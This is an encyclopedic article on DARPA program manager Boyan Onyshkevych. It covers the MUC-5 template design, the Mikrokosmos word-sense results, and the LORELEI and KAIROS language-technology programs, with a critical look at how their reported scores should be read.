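# Boyan Onyshkevych at DARPA and the LORELEI and KAIROS programs

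## Who Boyan Onyshkevych is and what they worked on before DARPA

Boyan Onyshkevych is a language technologist at the US Department of Defense who joined the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the department's agency for high-risk research, as a program manager in 2013. Onyshkevych ran LORELEI, a program to quickly build translation and other language tools for languages with little data. In 2019 they launched KAIROS, a program to make software understand events using schemas, general patterns for how a kind of event unfolds. Onyshkevych had published since the early 1990s on two problems underlying both programs: how to turn text into structured records, and how much a computer must know about the world to do so.

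Onyshkevych's official biography, an archived DARPA staff page, gives little more than the year of joining, the office (the Information Innovation Office, home to most of the agency's computer science) and research interests, chiefly language technology and knowledge-based systems. A 1991 paper with Sergei Nirenburg, *Lexicon, Ontology and Text Meaning*, lists Onyshkevych under both the Department of Defense and Carnegie Mellon University, so the doctoral work apparently overlapped with government employment. Nirenburg led much of the research on knowledge-based translation that Onyshkevych joined. The doctoral thesis, *An Ontological-Semantic Framework for Text Analysis*, dates from 1997, and Nirenburg, McShane and Beale cite it in *Operative Strategies in Ontological Semantics* (2003). Onyshkevych's page in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of papers on language technology, lists papers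 from 1991 to 1998 and then none until 2021, though it omits at least one journal article on LORELEI from 2018.

The end of the DARPA term is harder to date, but Onyshkevych probably left between the launch of KAIROS and early 2021. In March 2021, Tzoukermann, Christianson and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in Low-Resource and Endangered Languages*, gave Onyshkevych, one of the four authors, a Department of Defense address at Fort Meade, Maryland. Onyshkevych's papers also listed Fort Meade in 1993. A co-author who worked for DARPA as a contractor gave the agency's address in Arlington.

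### What a program manager decides

DARPA runs no laboratories. Its program managers, about a hundred of them, choose problems and pay outside teams, which DARPA calls performers, to work on them. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist who was a program manager in Onyshkevych's office from 2011 to 2014, describes the process in *Serving as a DARPA PM* (Fisher, 2021). A new manager develops an idea by answering a standard list of questions, including what is new in the approach, what it will cost, and what the mid-term and final "exams" will be. The manager then has thirty minutes to pitch the program to the agency's leaders and another thirty to answer their questions. If they approve, the manager writes the public call for proposals, picks the teams with the help of a panel of government experts, and follows their progress through site visits, meetings and reports.

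DARPA managers have unusual freedom in choosing projects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), managers at the National Science Foundation must use peer review panels and mostly follow their rankings, whereas a DARPA manager may skip peer review. The head of the office and the agency's director still have to agree before a project starts or ends. Managers also serve short terms. The Congressional Research Service puts the usual term at three to five years, DARPA's *Program Managers* page at less than five, and Fisher gives six as the maximum. A manager who arrived in 2013 and launched a program in 2019 was at the top of that range.

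Fisher writes that a manager does technical work only "very occasionally", so credit for the systems in LORELEI and KAIROS belongs to the performers. The choice of problem and the design of the tests are better evidence of what Onyshkevych thought worth doing, although DARPA's leaders had to approve those too.

Onyshkevych is linked to two other DARPA programs, DEFT and AIDA. The National Academies' *Learning from Multi-Source Data* records that Onyshkevych presented DEFT, a program to turn large volumes of text into structured data, at a workshop in 2017. DARPA's solicitation for DEFT names Bonnie Dorr as program manager, so Onyshkevych did not start it. When DARPA (2017) announced AIDA, a program to generate competing interpretations of events from several media, it quoted Onyshkevych as a program manager in the Information Innovation Office. This suggests that Onyshkevych managed AIDA,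 though the announcement does not quite say so.

### Templates, and what one missing figure costs

Onyshkevych worked on templates for information extraction, the task of turning text into structured records of who did what, where and when. A template is a fixed set of record types, each with slots to fill, and people have to design it before software can extract anything. Onyshkevych's work was for TIPSTER, a US government program meant to make extraction technology usable in agencies' daily work, and for the Fifth Message Understanding Conference (MUC-5) in August 1993. At MUC-5, research teams ran their systems on the same documents, and the organisers scored the output against templates that human analysts had filled in.

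Onyshkevych alone wrote *Template Design for Information Extraction* (1993), which explains the design. It begins with the problems in the earlier approach. The two previous conferences had used reports of terrorism and a "flat" template, a single form with 24 slots. Names went in one slot and nationalities in another, so if an article named two targets of different nationalities, nothing in the form showed which nationality belonged to which name. The designers had to add a cross-reference notation to connect them. Much of the form also stayed blank when an article had no relevant information, for instance when an attack had no human targets.

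TIPSTER and MUC-5 replaced the single form with linked objects. Each object held information about one thing, event or relationship and contained pointers to other objects. In the joint-venture domain, one of two subject areas in the exercise, every company got its own ENTITY object with slots for name, aliases, type, location and nationality. Location and nationality can differ, as with Honda USA, a Japanese company located in the United States. The ENTITY object also pointed to associated people and facilities and to the ventures the company had joined. An article with five companies produced five such objects, and an irrelevant article produced only a header.

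Linked objects solved the cross-reference problem but created new difficulties, so Onyshkevych drew up a list of design criteria. A template should be able to represent everything the task needs ("descriptive adequacy"), and do so unambiguously enough for other software to use without further inference ("clarity"). There should be only one legal way to record a given fact ("determinacy"). The objects should match concepts that the human analysts already have ("perspicuity"). Adding information should only add to the structure, without requiring anyone to rearrange what is already there ("monotonicity"). Onyshkevych added that the application also imposes limits, including some set by the scoring method, and that designers should be able to reuse objects in new domains.

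These goals conflict, and by Onyshkevych's own account the MUC-5 template failed to meet several of them. PERSON objects recorded an executive's job as a permanent trait, so the template could not show the head of a parent company moving to run the new subsidiary. A second PERSON object for the new job would have captured the move, but then each PERSON object would no longer have represented a different person. The template also failed the determinacy goal in how it recorded products. If a venture was to make diesel trucks and four-door sedans, some analysts put both in one INDUSTRY object and others made two, so a system could lose points even when its answer matched that of some analysts.

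The failure of monotonicity had the worst effect on scores. An ACTIVITY object, which described what a joint venture would do, could point to two INDUSTRY objects, but a revenue figure belonged to the ACTIVITY. If the article gave revenue for only one of the two industries, the rules required the analyst to create a separate ACTIVITY for each industry and attach the figure to the relevant one. A system that missed the revenue but read everything else correctly would have no reason to make this split, so it would produce one ACTIVITY pointing to both industries. Compared with the answer key, its output would lack the REVENUE object and one ACTIVITY object, and the remaining ACTIVITY would have an extra INDUSTRY. Missing the revenue therefore caused three errors, and Onyshkevych noted that the scoring penalty was "far greater than for one object".

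The joint venture example shows that extraction scores in general depend partly on the template's design. The same misreading can affect the score very differently under two templates that record the same facts. Anyone who sets a test for such systems has to make these design choices, as Onyshkevych later did with LORELEI's situation frames, a template for needs in a disaster.

### Scripts and schemas

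A template has places only for what a text states, but readers also constantly rely on knowing what usually happens. Nirenburg and colleagues give the example "John made a good cake though the oven was not hot enough." The writer says "the oven" without having mentioned one before, and readers understand because they know people bake cakes in ovens. Software can draw the same inference if its knowledge base lists the oven as the default instrument of baking.

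In the 1970s, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson had proposed writing such knowledge down in units called scripts. A script describes a familiar situation, with its participants and the usual course of events, so that a program can predict what will happen and infer what the writer left out. KAIROS adopted the broader term schema, which means a general pattern for a kind of event, giving its steps, their order, the participants' roles and the constraints on them. Unlike a template, a schema supports predictions. If a filled template records that a bomb exploded in a market, a schema for bombings adds that somebody must have obtained the materials beforehand and that an investigation will probably follow.

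Both need an ontology, a structured inventory of concepts and the relations between them. In an ontology, an oven is a kind of appliance, baking is a kind of food preparation, and a relation called INSTRUMENT connects ovens and baking. In Onyshkevych and Nirenburg's *A Lexicon for Knowledge-Based MT*, the ontology supplies both the units in which a machine translation program writes down the meaning of a text and the world knowledge the program uses to choose between possible meanings.

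### Mikrokosmos and the word "fuente"

Mikrokosmos, a translation system at New Mexico State University partly funded by the Department of Defense, was tested on that second job using Spanish newswire. Its ontology had about 5,000 concepts, each with an average of 16 attributes and relations. Its builders wrote 7,000 Spanish dictionary entries by hand, then used rules to expand them to about 37,000. *Word Sense Disambiguation: Why Statistics When We Have These Numbers?*, a 1997 paper by Mahesh, Nirenburg, Onyshkevych and three others, reported how well the system picked the right sense of ambiguous words. The subtitle was aimed at the rival approach, which learned from large collections of text.

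Their worked example is "Fuentes financieras consultadas no preciso el monto" ("Financial sources consulted did not specify the amount"). The dictionary had three senses for "fuente": a media source, a fountain and a plate. The ontology's concept for consulting required whatever one consults to be HUMAN, so the program had to determine how well each sense of "fuente" met that constraint.

A simple program would reject any sense that is not a kind of human. That fails on ordinary prose, because writers constantly use one thing to stand for another, as when a newspaper reports that a company "refused to comment". Mikrokosmos instead treated the ontology as a network and looked for the cheapest path from each candidate sense to HUMAN. Steps along "is a" links cost nothing in the simplest case. Steps along other relations were allowed at a price, and the price could depend on the steps already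 taken. The results came out as follows:

- A media source is a human by "is a" links alone, through the concepts of a communication role and a social role. It scored 1.0.
- A fountain reaches HUMAN only because humans produce fountains. The "produced by" relation brought its score down to 0.80.
- A plate reaches HUMAN the same way, but the path climbs through many more "is a" links before it finds the "produced by" relation, and each carries a small charge when combined with a relation of that sort. It scored 0.74.

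Based on this constraint alone, the program would choose the media source. Real sentences had about 240 such constraints on average, and a separate search procedure combined them to find the best set of senses for the whole sentence. For one sentence with 235 billion possible combinations, it needed to examine only 327. The program then wrote out the text's meaning. In this case, the meaning included a consulting event and a specifying event, which was marked negative and had the same media source as its agent.

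The path search seems to be Onyshkevych's particular contribution, since Nirenburg and colleagues later cited the 1997 thesis for it under the name Ontosearch. It also complicates the contrast with statistics in the paper's subtitle, because although people built the ontology, the team derived the path costs from data. They assembled training examples, each a pair of concepts with the correct path between them, and used an optimisation algorithm to search for the costs that best reproduced those paths.

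### How good was 97%?

Mahesh and colleagues reported that Mikrokosmos chose the right sense for about 97% of open-class words (roughly the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). Most of these words had only one sense in the dictionary, so the program could not get them wrong. Its accuracy on words with more than one sense was therefore lower.

| Text | Open-class words | Ambiguous words | Ambiguous words right | Score as reported |
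|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 | 57 | 51 (89%) | 97% |
| 2 | 167 | 42 | 41 (98%) | 99% |
| 3 | 177 | 57 | 45 (79%) | 93% |
| 4 | 177 | 35 | 34 (97%) | 99% |
| Unseen | 104 | 26 | 23 (88%) | 97.1% |

Over the first four texts, the program resolved 171 of 191 ambiguous words, or about 90%. Syntactic analysis settled 72 of the 191, about 38%, before the program used the ontology. If all 72 were right, the ontology and its search resolved 99 of the remaining 119, or 83%. That is still respectable for 1997, on whole newspaper articles, but well below 97%.

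The first four texts also came from the set of about 400 that the team had used to build the dictionary and the ontology. Only the fifth text, which had 26 ambiguous words, was new to the system. Nineteen of the words in that text were missing from the dictionary, and the program treated them all as unambiguous. The team estimated that three or four of them had more than one sense. Counting those as failures would lower the result on ambiguous words from 88% to between 77% and 79%.

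In a further experiment, the team added 40 new senses to about 30 words, and correctness fell by what Mahesh and colleagues described as "only 3.6%". But correctness had started at 97%, so the drop more than doubled the errors. This suggests that the score depended a good deal on how few senses the dictionary listed.

Given the subtitle, the paper's biggest gap is that it reports no results from a statistical system on the same texts, or from a simple baseline such as always choosing each word's most common sense. The results show that a hand-built ontology could handle real newswire, but not that it did so better than a statistical system would have.

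The paper's case against statistics therefore rests mostly on argument. Mahesh and colleagues accepted that statistical methods work well "on carefully chosen domains and training corpora", but held that they do less well across a wide variety of subjects. The articles in Mikrokosmos's own main experiment were all about company mergers and acquisitions. Their stronger objection was that a statistical method doesn't show why it chose a meaning, or how the chosen meanings combine into the meaning of a sentence. A translation system needs that sentence meaning before it can write the sentence in another language. Mikrokosmos could show the path from "fuente" to HUMAN and produce a complete representation of the sentence's meaning.

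They also acknowledged a weakness in their own approach. They wrote that scripts "remarkably" simplify the choice of word senses but require detailed knowledge of each possible scenario, which is often "prohibitively expensive" to acquire for a system meant to handle any subject. The paper's six authors made both judgments jointly, and nothing in it attributes either one to Onyshkevych. KAIROS took up the problem of acquiring this knowledge two decades later by trying to have software learn the schemas.

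By 1997 Mahesh and colleagues were already regretting a "predominant shift" of attention towards statistical methods. Six years later Nirenburg and colleagues were still extending their ontology by hand, but they now wanted to use statistics from large text collections as additional evidence for it. Most of the field went further and replaced dictionaries and ontologies with annotated examples, which they used to train first statistical models and then neural networks. Researchers then had to write down much less knowledge by hand, but they needed large amounts of translated and annotated text, which few of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have.

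## LORELEI, the program for languages with little data

Haitian Creole was one of the languages without such data when an earthquake struck Haiti in 2010. About 10 million people speak it, but translation software barely covered it. According to the technology news site Motherboard, foreign troops and aid workers had medicine and clean water but could not ask local people where these supplies were needed most, and there were far too few human translators.

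LORELEI, short for Low Resource Languages for Emergent Incidents, was DARPA's response to this kind of emergency. According to DARPA's *LORELEI* page, existing methods take several years and tens of millions of dollars per language, mostly to build collections of translated or transcribed text. Nobody can predict which language the next emergency will involve, and DARPA called covering all 7,000 languages this way "an unattainable goal". It wanted the first useful results within 24 hours of a new language becoming important.

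DARPA reasoned that even perfect translation would leave analysts with more material than they could use, so LORELEI aimed at "situational awareness", meaning a usable picture of what is happening and where. In DARPA's *LORELEI Imagines Rapid Automated Language Toolkit* (2015), Onyshkevych described a system that would pick out names, events, sentiment and relationships from news and social media in any language, "based on the system's understanding of other languages". In the same announcement, he also gave a more ambitious goal, "idiomatic understanding of language as a whole", with particular attention to disaster vocabulary. The program's later tests fit the first description much better.

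### The teams and the plan

DARPA gave first-phase contracts to 13 organisations. Eight were universities: Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, Johns Hopkins, Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania, Texas at El Paso, and Washington. Three more were the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) and the companies Next Century Corporation and Raytheon BBN. The other two, the company Appen and the University of Pennsylvania's Linguistic Data Consortium, supplied language data.

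The plan was to replace most of the missing data with knowledge of other languages. Some of that knowledge would come from language universals, patterns found in nearly all languages. Motherboard's example is that in short declarative sentences the subject almost always comes before the object, so a program that has identified one can guess at the other. The rest would come from related languages with more data. Motherboard pointed out that this second approach is limited, because Nigeria alone has hundreds of languages from dozens of lineages, and many of the related languages that could help have little data themselves.

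The Linguistic Data Consortium built a data pack for each language. *Basic Language Resources for 31 Languages (Plus English)*, by Tracey and Strassel, lists 24 "representative" languages, which the teams used for development, and seven incident languages, which DARPA kept secret until each test began. The program summary by Tzoukermann and colleagues gives 23 representative and nine incident languages, though its appendix lists ten incident languages. The consortium's count is safer because it made the packs. A representative pack was meant to hold at least 2 million words of text, 900,000 words of translated text, a dictionary, a short grammar and several kinds of annotation.

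The choice of test languages made the problem somewhat easier than "any language" suggests. The consortium left out languages that most of their speakers do not read and write. An incident language also needed a fair amount of digital text, enough native speakers to prepare the answer key, and a related language among the representative languages, such as Tagalog for Ilocano. Many of the world's languages would fail at least one of these conditions.

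### How an evaluation worked

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, ran the tests under the name LoReHLT. There were four annual rounds: Uyghur in 2016, Tigrinya and Oromo in 2017, Kinyarwanda and Sinhala in 2018, and Odia and Ilocano in 2019. NIST (2019) laid down these steps for the last round:

1. On July 15 the teams received all the data in encrypted form.
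2. On the afternoon of July 16 the Linguistic Data Consortium named the two languages. NIST released the keys to the test documents and to a first training pack, which held material from before the disaster. For each language the pack was to contain roughly 225,000 words of text, 300,000 words of translated text, a dictionary of about 10,000 entries, and aids such as grammar books and lists of place names.
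3. The teams had 24 hours to submit their first outputs. For each language and task they could spend one hour with a native speaker, by telephone or internet.
4. NIST then released up to 1.5 million more words in each language, written during or after the disaster, and up to 50,000 words of English about it. Final outputs were due a week later, on July 24. By then each team could have used five hours of a native speaker's time per language and task.

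The disasters were real and already over, so NIST's "time machine principle" barred teams from searching for information about them or asking the native speaker what happened. The speaker could not be a professional linguist or see the test documents.

The first two rounds had a third deadline, which Tzoukermann and colleagues put at one month. In 2017 it came after three weeks, according to Dawson's *An Extra Challenge in a Crisis*, which follows ISI's team from the announcement on August 7 to the final translation test on August 28. NIST (2018) dropped the third deadline. *Overview of the DARPA LORELEI Program* (Christianson, Duncan and Onyshkevych, 2018) explains that NIST and DARPA had at first opened the tests to outside researchers to encourage wider progress. Only performers could enter the 2019 round.

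In 2019 each team could submit up to 50 outputs per task, language and training condition at each deadline, without seeing any scores. NIST then compared teams by their best-scoring outputs. A relief agency would have to choose a system without knowing which would score best, so the published top scores are somewhat higher than it could expect.

### The three tasks

**Machine translation** meant translating documents from the incident language into English.

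In **entity discovery and linking**, a system first found every name of a person, organisation, place or political unit such as a city or country. It then linked each name to an entry in a database, most of which came from GeoNames, a public list of millions of places. If the database had no matching entry, the system had to group the names that referred to the same thing. Linking lets an aid worker locate a village on a map even when its name is written in an unfamiliar script.

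**Situation frames** were the new task designed for LORELEI. A situation frame records a need in a disaster and the place where it exists. The eight kinds of need were evacuation, food, infrastructure, medical assistance, rescue, shelter, utilities and water. Three further types covered "issues" that could hinder relief, such as civil unrest. Tracey and Strassel give the example of a report that a landslide has hit Guinsaugon, in the Philippines, flattening the village and destroying housing. The correct frame lists shelter and infrastructure as the needs, Guinsaugon as the place, "current" as the status, and high values for scope and severity.

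The report in this example never states that anyone needs shelter, so readers have to infer it, and they infer different things. In the first year, agreement between human annotators was below 60%, compared with 67–90% for marking names. The consortium concluded that many documents had more than one correct answer, and it chose to score systems against several annotators' answers instead of redesigning the task. Situation frames therefore did not meet Onyshkevych's 1993 goal of "determinacy", which was to have only one legal way to record each fact. Perhaps no template that depends on this much inference could meet it. The consortium did replace one field, a yes-or-no question about whether a situation was "urgent", with separate scales for scope and severity, because annotators disagreed about it so often.

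### One team in the final round

*University of Pennsylvania LoReHLT 2019 Submission* (Mayhew, Tsygankova et al., 2019) describes how a team handled Odia and Ilocano with no experience of either language. Odia is written in its own script and has about 38 million native speakers in eastern India. Ilocano has about 9 million in the northern Philippines, uses the Latin alphabet and resembles Tagalog.

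For names, the team started from multilingual BERT, a neural language model that Google had trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. Neither test language was among them. The model's vocabulary included the letters used in Ilocano but no Odia characters, so it would have treated nearly every Odia word as unknown. The team added new word fragments to the vocabulary and continued the training on Odia with Bengali, Hindi and English. For Ilocano, it used Tagalog, Indonesian and English.

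The team also needed example texts with the names marked. Its members could not read the languages, so they marked names using romanised spelling and lists of likely names and disaster words. The native speakers then corrected part of this work, which took them less time than marking the text from scratch. By the end the team had marked 3,711 names in Odia and 4,847 in Ilocano.

The table gives F-scores on a scale of 0 to 100, except in the linking row, which uses a related measure. An F-score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of outputs that are right) and recall (the share of true items found). The last row gives the same submissions' scores on the English documents in the test.

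| | Odia, 24 hours | Odia, final | Ilocano, 24 hours | Ilocano, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 14.2 | 79.4 | 70.9 | 79.5 |
| Finding and linking names | 8.2 | 56.6 | 34.6 | 54.7 |
| Finding names in English | 65.8 | 58.1 | 64.7 | 45.9 |

The final scores for finding names were the best in the evaluation for both languages, but the 24-hour scores are a better test of DARPA's original promise. The one-day Ilocano system learned almost entirely from names marked in English, Spanish, Tagalog and Indonesian, and came within nine points of the final result. Mayhew and colleagues attribute this to similarities between the languages, including shared words and capitalisation habits. Odia offered much less of that help, and the team's one-day system, which used simpler word vectors and a small set of marked names, was close to useless.

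The best Odia result was also partly luck. Someone forgot to run the team's usual clean-up step on one submission, and it scored 79.4, while the version with the step scored 74.4. The team could not know which was better until NIST released the scores.

For situation frames, the team trained its software on English examples. One method sorted passages directly into types of need. Another turned each type into a sentence, such as one stating that people are short of food, and estimated whether the passage implied it. The team's best F-scores for identifying the type were 37.8 on Odia, the highest of any team, and 34.1 on Ilocano, where the highest was 39.0. The official medians were 18.0 and 22.8. BERT had been very useful for names but did not help here, as the team's best systems with it reached 32.9 on Odia and 30.1 on Ilocano.

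When both the type and the place had to be right, the team's best scores fell to 16.8 on Odia and 9.7 on Ilocano. Places had also been hard to identify in the first trial of situation frames from speech, which Malandrakis, Glembek and Narayanan ran on Mandarin and Uyghur recordings (*Extracting Situation Frames from non-English Speech*). That trial used a different measure, the area under a precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The best systems reached about 0.3 for the type of need. Only one of six teams attempted places, and it scored about 0.02.

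### Why "85% of English" is hard to interpret

The program's own summary of the final round is far more favorable than these figures. Tzoukermann and colleagues, including Onyshkevych, report that name recognition in the surprise languages was "almost indistinguishable" from the same systems' performance in English. They also report that the systems did 85% as well on situation frames in Odia and Ilocano as in English.

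Comparing results with English is a reasonable way to measure how much performance drops in a language with little data, which was LORELEI's research question, but it does not show how good the English result was. A system reaches 85% whether it scores 40 in English and 34 in Odia or 90 and 76.5. The summary does not state which measure the 85% refers to. If it was the F-score for need types, the best results of 37.8 and 39.0 would imply an English score of only about 45. With precision and recall both at 38%, a system would miss about 62% of the needs, and about 62% of those it reported would be wrong.

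The comparison also depends on how hard the teams worked on English. Pennsylvania's best Odia submission scored 79.4 on Odia names and 58.1 on English ones, so its Odia score was 137% of its English score. Mayhew and colleagues explain that they put little effort into English because the exercise was focused on the incident languages. Their ratio does not mean that Odia is easier than English, and a program-wide ratio could be inflated in the same way if other teams had similar priorities.

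The scores for situation frames are low partly because the task is difficult. If trained native speakers agree less than 60% of the time, software shouldn't be expected to score 90. That makes the results more respectable as research, but no more useful to an aid coordinator who has to decide where to send trucks.

### The Montenegro exercise

LORELEI also worked with MIT Lincoln Laboratory to test its technology in three disaster exercises in Bosnia, North Macedonia and Montenegro. In the 2019 exercise in Montenegro, participants posted messages in Montenegrin as if on social media. LORELEI software turned them into alerts giving the type of need and its location, and the organisers responded, for instance by sending fire or rescue equipment. The exercise required a new type of situation frame for wildfires, which researchers added within 24 hours.

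Of the 811 messages, 332 contained a need and 479 had nothing relevant. Tzoukermann and colleagues report precision of 60.2%, recall of 72.0% and an F-score of 65.6%. They regard figures above 50% as high enough to consider real use, and take these results as evidence that the systems would probably be useful in operations.

However, these figures count a detected need as a success even when the software gave it the wrong type. If a message asked for medical help and the system reported a need for water, that counted as correct. The authors give the accuracy of the types separately, as 70.5%. Multiplying by it gives the share of alerts that were right about the type, and the share of real needs that the system both found and labelled correctly:

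| | Any need detected | Need detected with the right type |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60.2% | 42% |
| Recall | 72.0% | 51% |
| F-score | 65.6% | 46% |

By the stricter count, the F-score falls below the authors' 50% line. If each of the 332 messages had contained exactly one need, the system would have raised about 400 alerts. About 170 would have named the right need, 70 would have named the wrong one, and 160 would have been false alarms. The system would have missed more than 90 needs entirely. These figures don't measure whether the location was right, which was the weakest point in the laboratory tests.

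The looser count still has some value, because a human dispatcher who reads the flagged message can correct a wrong label, and going through 400 alerts takes less time than reading 811 messages. Tzoukermann and colleagues write that the organisers could identify "all the disaster situations" reported in the messages. With recall of 72%, that is possible only if several messages described the same situation, so that missing one did little harm. The summary does not give the breakdown needed to check this. The participants wrote the messages for the exercise, and real ones might be harder to process.

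### Which methods worked

Neural translation, which uses a single neural network to translate, became useful partway through the program. In 2016 the ISI-led team relied on universal tools, rapid projection from other languages, and joint methods for translation and names, according to Hermjakob, Li and colleagues (2018) in *Incident-driven machine translation and name tagging for low-resource languages*. In *ELISA System Description for LoReHLT 2018*, Cardenas, Gowda and colleagues report that neural translation helped in 2018 after failing to help before, while some older techniques, including the use of related-language data for translation, had become unnecessary or a low priority.

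Along with better networks, the extra data probably helped. The 2018 packs contained much more translated text than earlier ones, with over 4 million English words for Kinyarwanda and 6 million for Sinhala. The files matched many sentences with the wrong translations, so the team had to realign them before they were much use. Cardenas and colleagues still called large amounts of clean data "paramount", though LORELEI aimed to do without them.

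Carnegie Mellon's team made the most use of data from other languages. *The ARIEL-CMU Systems for LoReHLT18* (Chaudhary, Dalmia and colleagues, 2019) describes how, before the 2018 test, the team gathered 1.7 billion translated sentence pairs covering 1,095 languages and trained one network on about 60 million of them. When the Linguistic Data Consortium announced the test languages, the team gave the network a new input vocabulary and continued training it on Kinyarwanda or Sinhala. This beat networks trained from scratch "by a large margin", though only on the team's own test of 79 Kinyarwanda and 233 Sinhala sentences. Because the network could already produce English, the team could also adapt it within the 24-hour limit.

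Training on related languages helped some systems more than others. Carnegie Mellon's first speech recogniser for Kinyarwanda, trained on Bible recordings, worked badly, so the team replaced it with one trained on Swahili and adapted with recordings from native speakers. In Pennsylvania's official results, a system trained on Ilocano and other languages scored 79.5 on Ilocano names, against 76.2 for one trained on Ilocano alone. The gain on Odia was only 0.4 points, which surprised the team because its own trials had suggested a much larger one.

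There is less evidence that language universals helped. Tzoukermann and colleagues list machine learning based on universals among the program's lasting advances, but they do not measure what it contributed. The teams applied the idea mostly through tools that work on any language, such as software that converts every script to the Latin or phonetic alphabet. Carnegie Mellon used the phonetic alphabet to let a Sinhala system learn from Hindi names. Such tools are useful, but converting scripts is quite different from using grammatical laws that hold across languages.

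Much of the improvement between the first and last deadlines came from human annotation. DARPA had wanted to end the reliance on huge hand-annotated collections, and the teams responded by quickly annotating small ones. In 2018 the ISI-led team used an interface that let English speakers mark names in languages they did not know, and annotated 7,900 Kinyarwanda and 5,297 Sinhala sentences by the second deadline. Tzoukermann and colleagues found that targeted annotation seemed to be the most effective use of native speakers' time. In Pennsylvania's trials, a system trained only on Bengali and Hindi scored 65.5 on Odia names. Adding Odia text that native speakers had checked raised the score to 68.8, and adding text that the software had labelled itself raised it to 71.5.

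## KAIROS and the case for learned event schemas

A LORELEI situation frame recorded a need and its place, but not what had caused the need or what was likely to happen next. On January 4, 2019, DARPA announced KAIROS (Knowledge-directed Artificial Intelligence Reasoning Over Schemas), a program about those connections. It dealt with complex events, such as a bombing or a disease outbreak, which are made of many linked smaller events. Evidence of a complex event is usually scattered: one article may report the theft of a van, a photograph may show the wreck, and a video in another language may show an arrest. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA announces KAIROS Proposers’ Day* reprints the agency's notice to prospective bidders, in which DARPA warned that people often overlook vital early signs because there is so much material.

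In DARPA's *Generating Actionable Understanding of Real-World Phenomena with AI* (2019), Onyshkevych said that finding the relevant connections "requires temporal information and event patterns", which existing tools had trouble capturing at scale. This appears to be Onyshkevych's only quoted statement about KAIROS. It doesn't mention schemas or address whether people should write the patterns or software should learn them. The argument for learning them comes from unsigned DARPA text.

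### What a schema contains

DARPA's example was a trip to the grocery store, which normally includes a purchase. The purchase schema has actions (payment), roles (buyer and seller) and a time constraint (the cashier scans the items before the buyer pays).

Real events vary more than this. *Schema Learning Corpus* (Chen, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) describes dining out in ten steps, from the guests' arrival to their departure. Guests who know the menu may order as soon as they sit down, and some restaurants take payment with the order, but nobody can eat a meal before it arrives. A useful schema therefore has to separate the steps that always come in a fixed order from those that only usually do, and mark some steps as optional.

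A schema of this kind supports only modest forecasts. According to The Sociable's *DARPA looks to predict future real-world events with AI* (2019), which drew on the program's solicitation, DARPA expected KAIROS to make generic predictions, such as that an election will probably have a winner after the voting ends, but did not expect it to forecast who would win.

### DARPA's argument for learning schemas

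DARPA's program page, *KAIROS*, starts from the claim that people make sense of events by fitting them into familiar patterns. Earlier software had used hand-written schemas, but these "were unable to scale" when software matched them to real data. Supervised machine learning, in which software learns from examples that people have labelled, needed too many examples to be practical. DARPA's solution was to have software learn schemas from large amounts of data and then use them to find complex events in new material.

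The page calls hand-written rules the "first wave" of AI and machine learning the "second wave", terms that came from the agency rather than the program. According to Galois' *John Launchbury*, the computer scientist John Launchbury began speaking of three waves in 2015 to put the research of Onyshkevych's office in context. In an October 2018 presentation, DARPA (2018) dated the first wave to the 1960s–1980s and the second from the 1990s onwards, and labeled them "describe" and "recognize". It labeled the third, still emerging, wave "explain", meaning software that reasons in context.

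Two months after the KAIROS launch, DARPA's deputy director, Peter Highnam, told a Senate subcommittee that tax preparation software was a success of first-wave AI, but that writing rules by hand takes so much time and money that it limits where people can use them (Highnam, 2019, *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*). Second-wave methods moved the expense to collecting, labelling and checking data. Highnam did not mention KAIROS, but his two complaints match those on the program's page.

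KAIROS was still meant to use statistical methods. It was supposed to learn from "big data", and its first stage involved classifying and clustering events. In another announcement, from November 2018, DARPA (2018) credited machine learning with major effects on speech understanding, image recognition and self-driving cars. The program aimed to use statistical learning to produce an explicit structure that people could read and other software could use.

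However, this argument applies only to learning from labelled examples, and researchers already had an alternative. A language model learns by predicting words in ordinary text, which nobody has to label. In *Decompositional Schema Induction and Prediction* (2021), the final report of the Johns Hopkins team in KAIROS, Van Durme and White recall having shown before the program that language modelling could also be used to learn schemas. The shortage of labelled data was therefore a good reason to avoid supervised learning, but not enough to show that software needed explicit schemas.

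### Two stages and the teams that built them

In the first stage, teams built a library of schemas. Their software was to detect small events in a large collection of documents, group similar ones, and work out which events tend to occur together and in what order. DARPA also wanted general schemas to serve as building blocks for more specific ones. A purchase schema, for example, could form part of a schema for car bombings, since the attacker has to buy a vehicle and materials.

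In the second stage, teams applied the library to new documents in several languages and media. A system had to extract the events, people and places, choose a schema that fitted them, and fill in the schema's steps. A step with no evidence could be an event that reporters had missed or one that had not happened yet.

DARPA divided the work into four technical areas. Pomerleau, a reporter for the defence news site C4ISRNET, wrote that the agency expected to fund several teams in each of the first two areas and one in each of the others. The first two matched the stages, and some performers worked on both, including Johns Hopkins. Other main participants were:

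- **IBM**, with Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute as a subcontractor. TWC's *Knowledge-directed Artificial Intelligence Reasoning Over Schemas (KAIROS)*, by the Rensselaer group involved, gives its role as expertise in large ontologies, languages for representing knowledge, and reasoning with them.
- **The University of Illinois**, which led the group behind RESIN, software that extracts events from text, images and video in more than one language and uses schemas to track them.
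- **ISI**, the University of Southern California institute that had also worked on LORELEI. Freedman, Hedges and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Event Schema Temporally and Transmodally (LESTAT)*, describe a process in which people and language software together built a schema library.
- **The Linguistic Data Consortium**, which supplied data and judged system outputs by hand, and **NIST**, which ran the evaluation.

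The consortium's main data set for learning schemas defines 100 complex events in 12 areas of life, from disasters to legal proceedings. It includes about 16.3 million background documents in English, Spanish and Russian. For the 100 events, annotators also searched the web for 3,691 English and Spanish documents and, in a selection of them, marked the evidence for individual steps. A system that learned only from English text would have missed some of this evidence. For disaster relief, for example, annotators marked seven seconds of a video about floods in Doncaster, England, as evidence for collecting aid, and a Spanish sentence about 47 tonnes of supplies flown to the Bahamas after a hurricane as evidence for transporting it.

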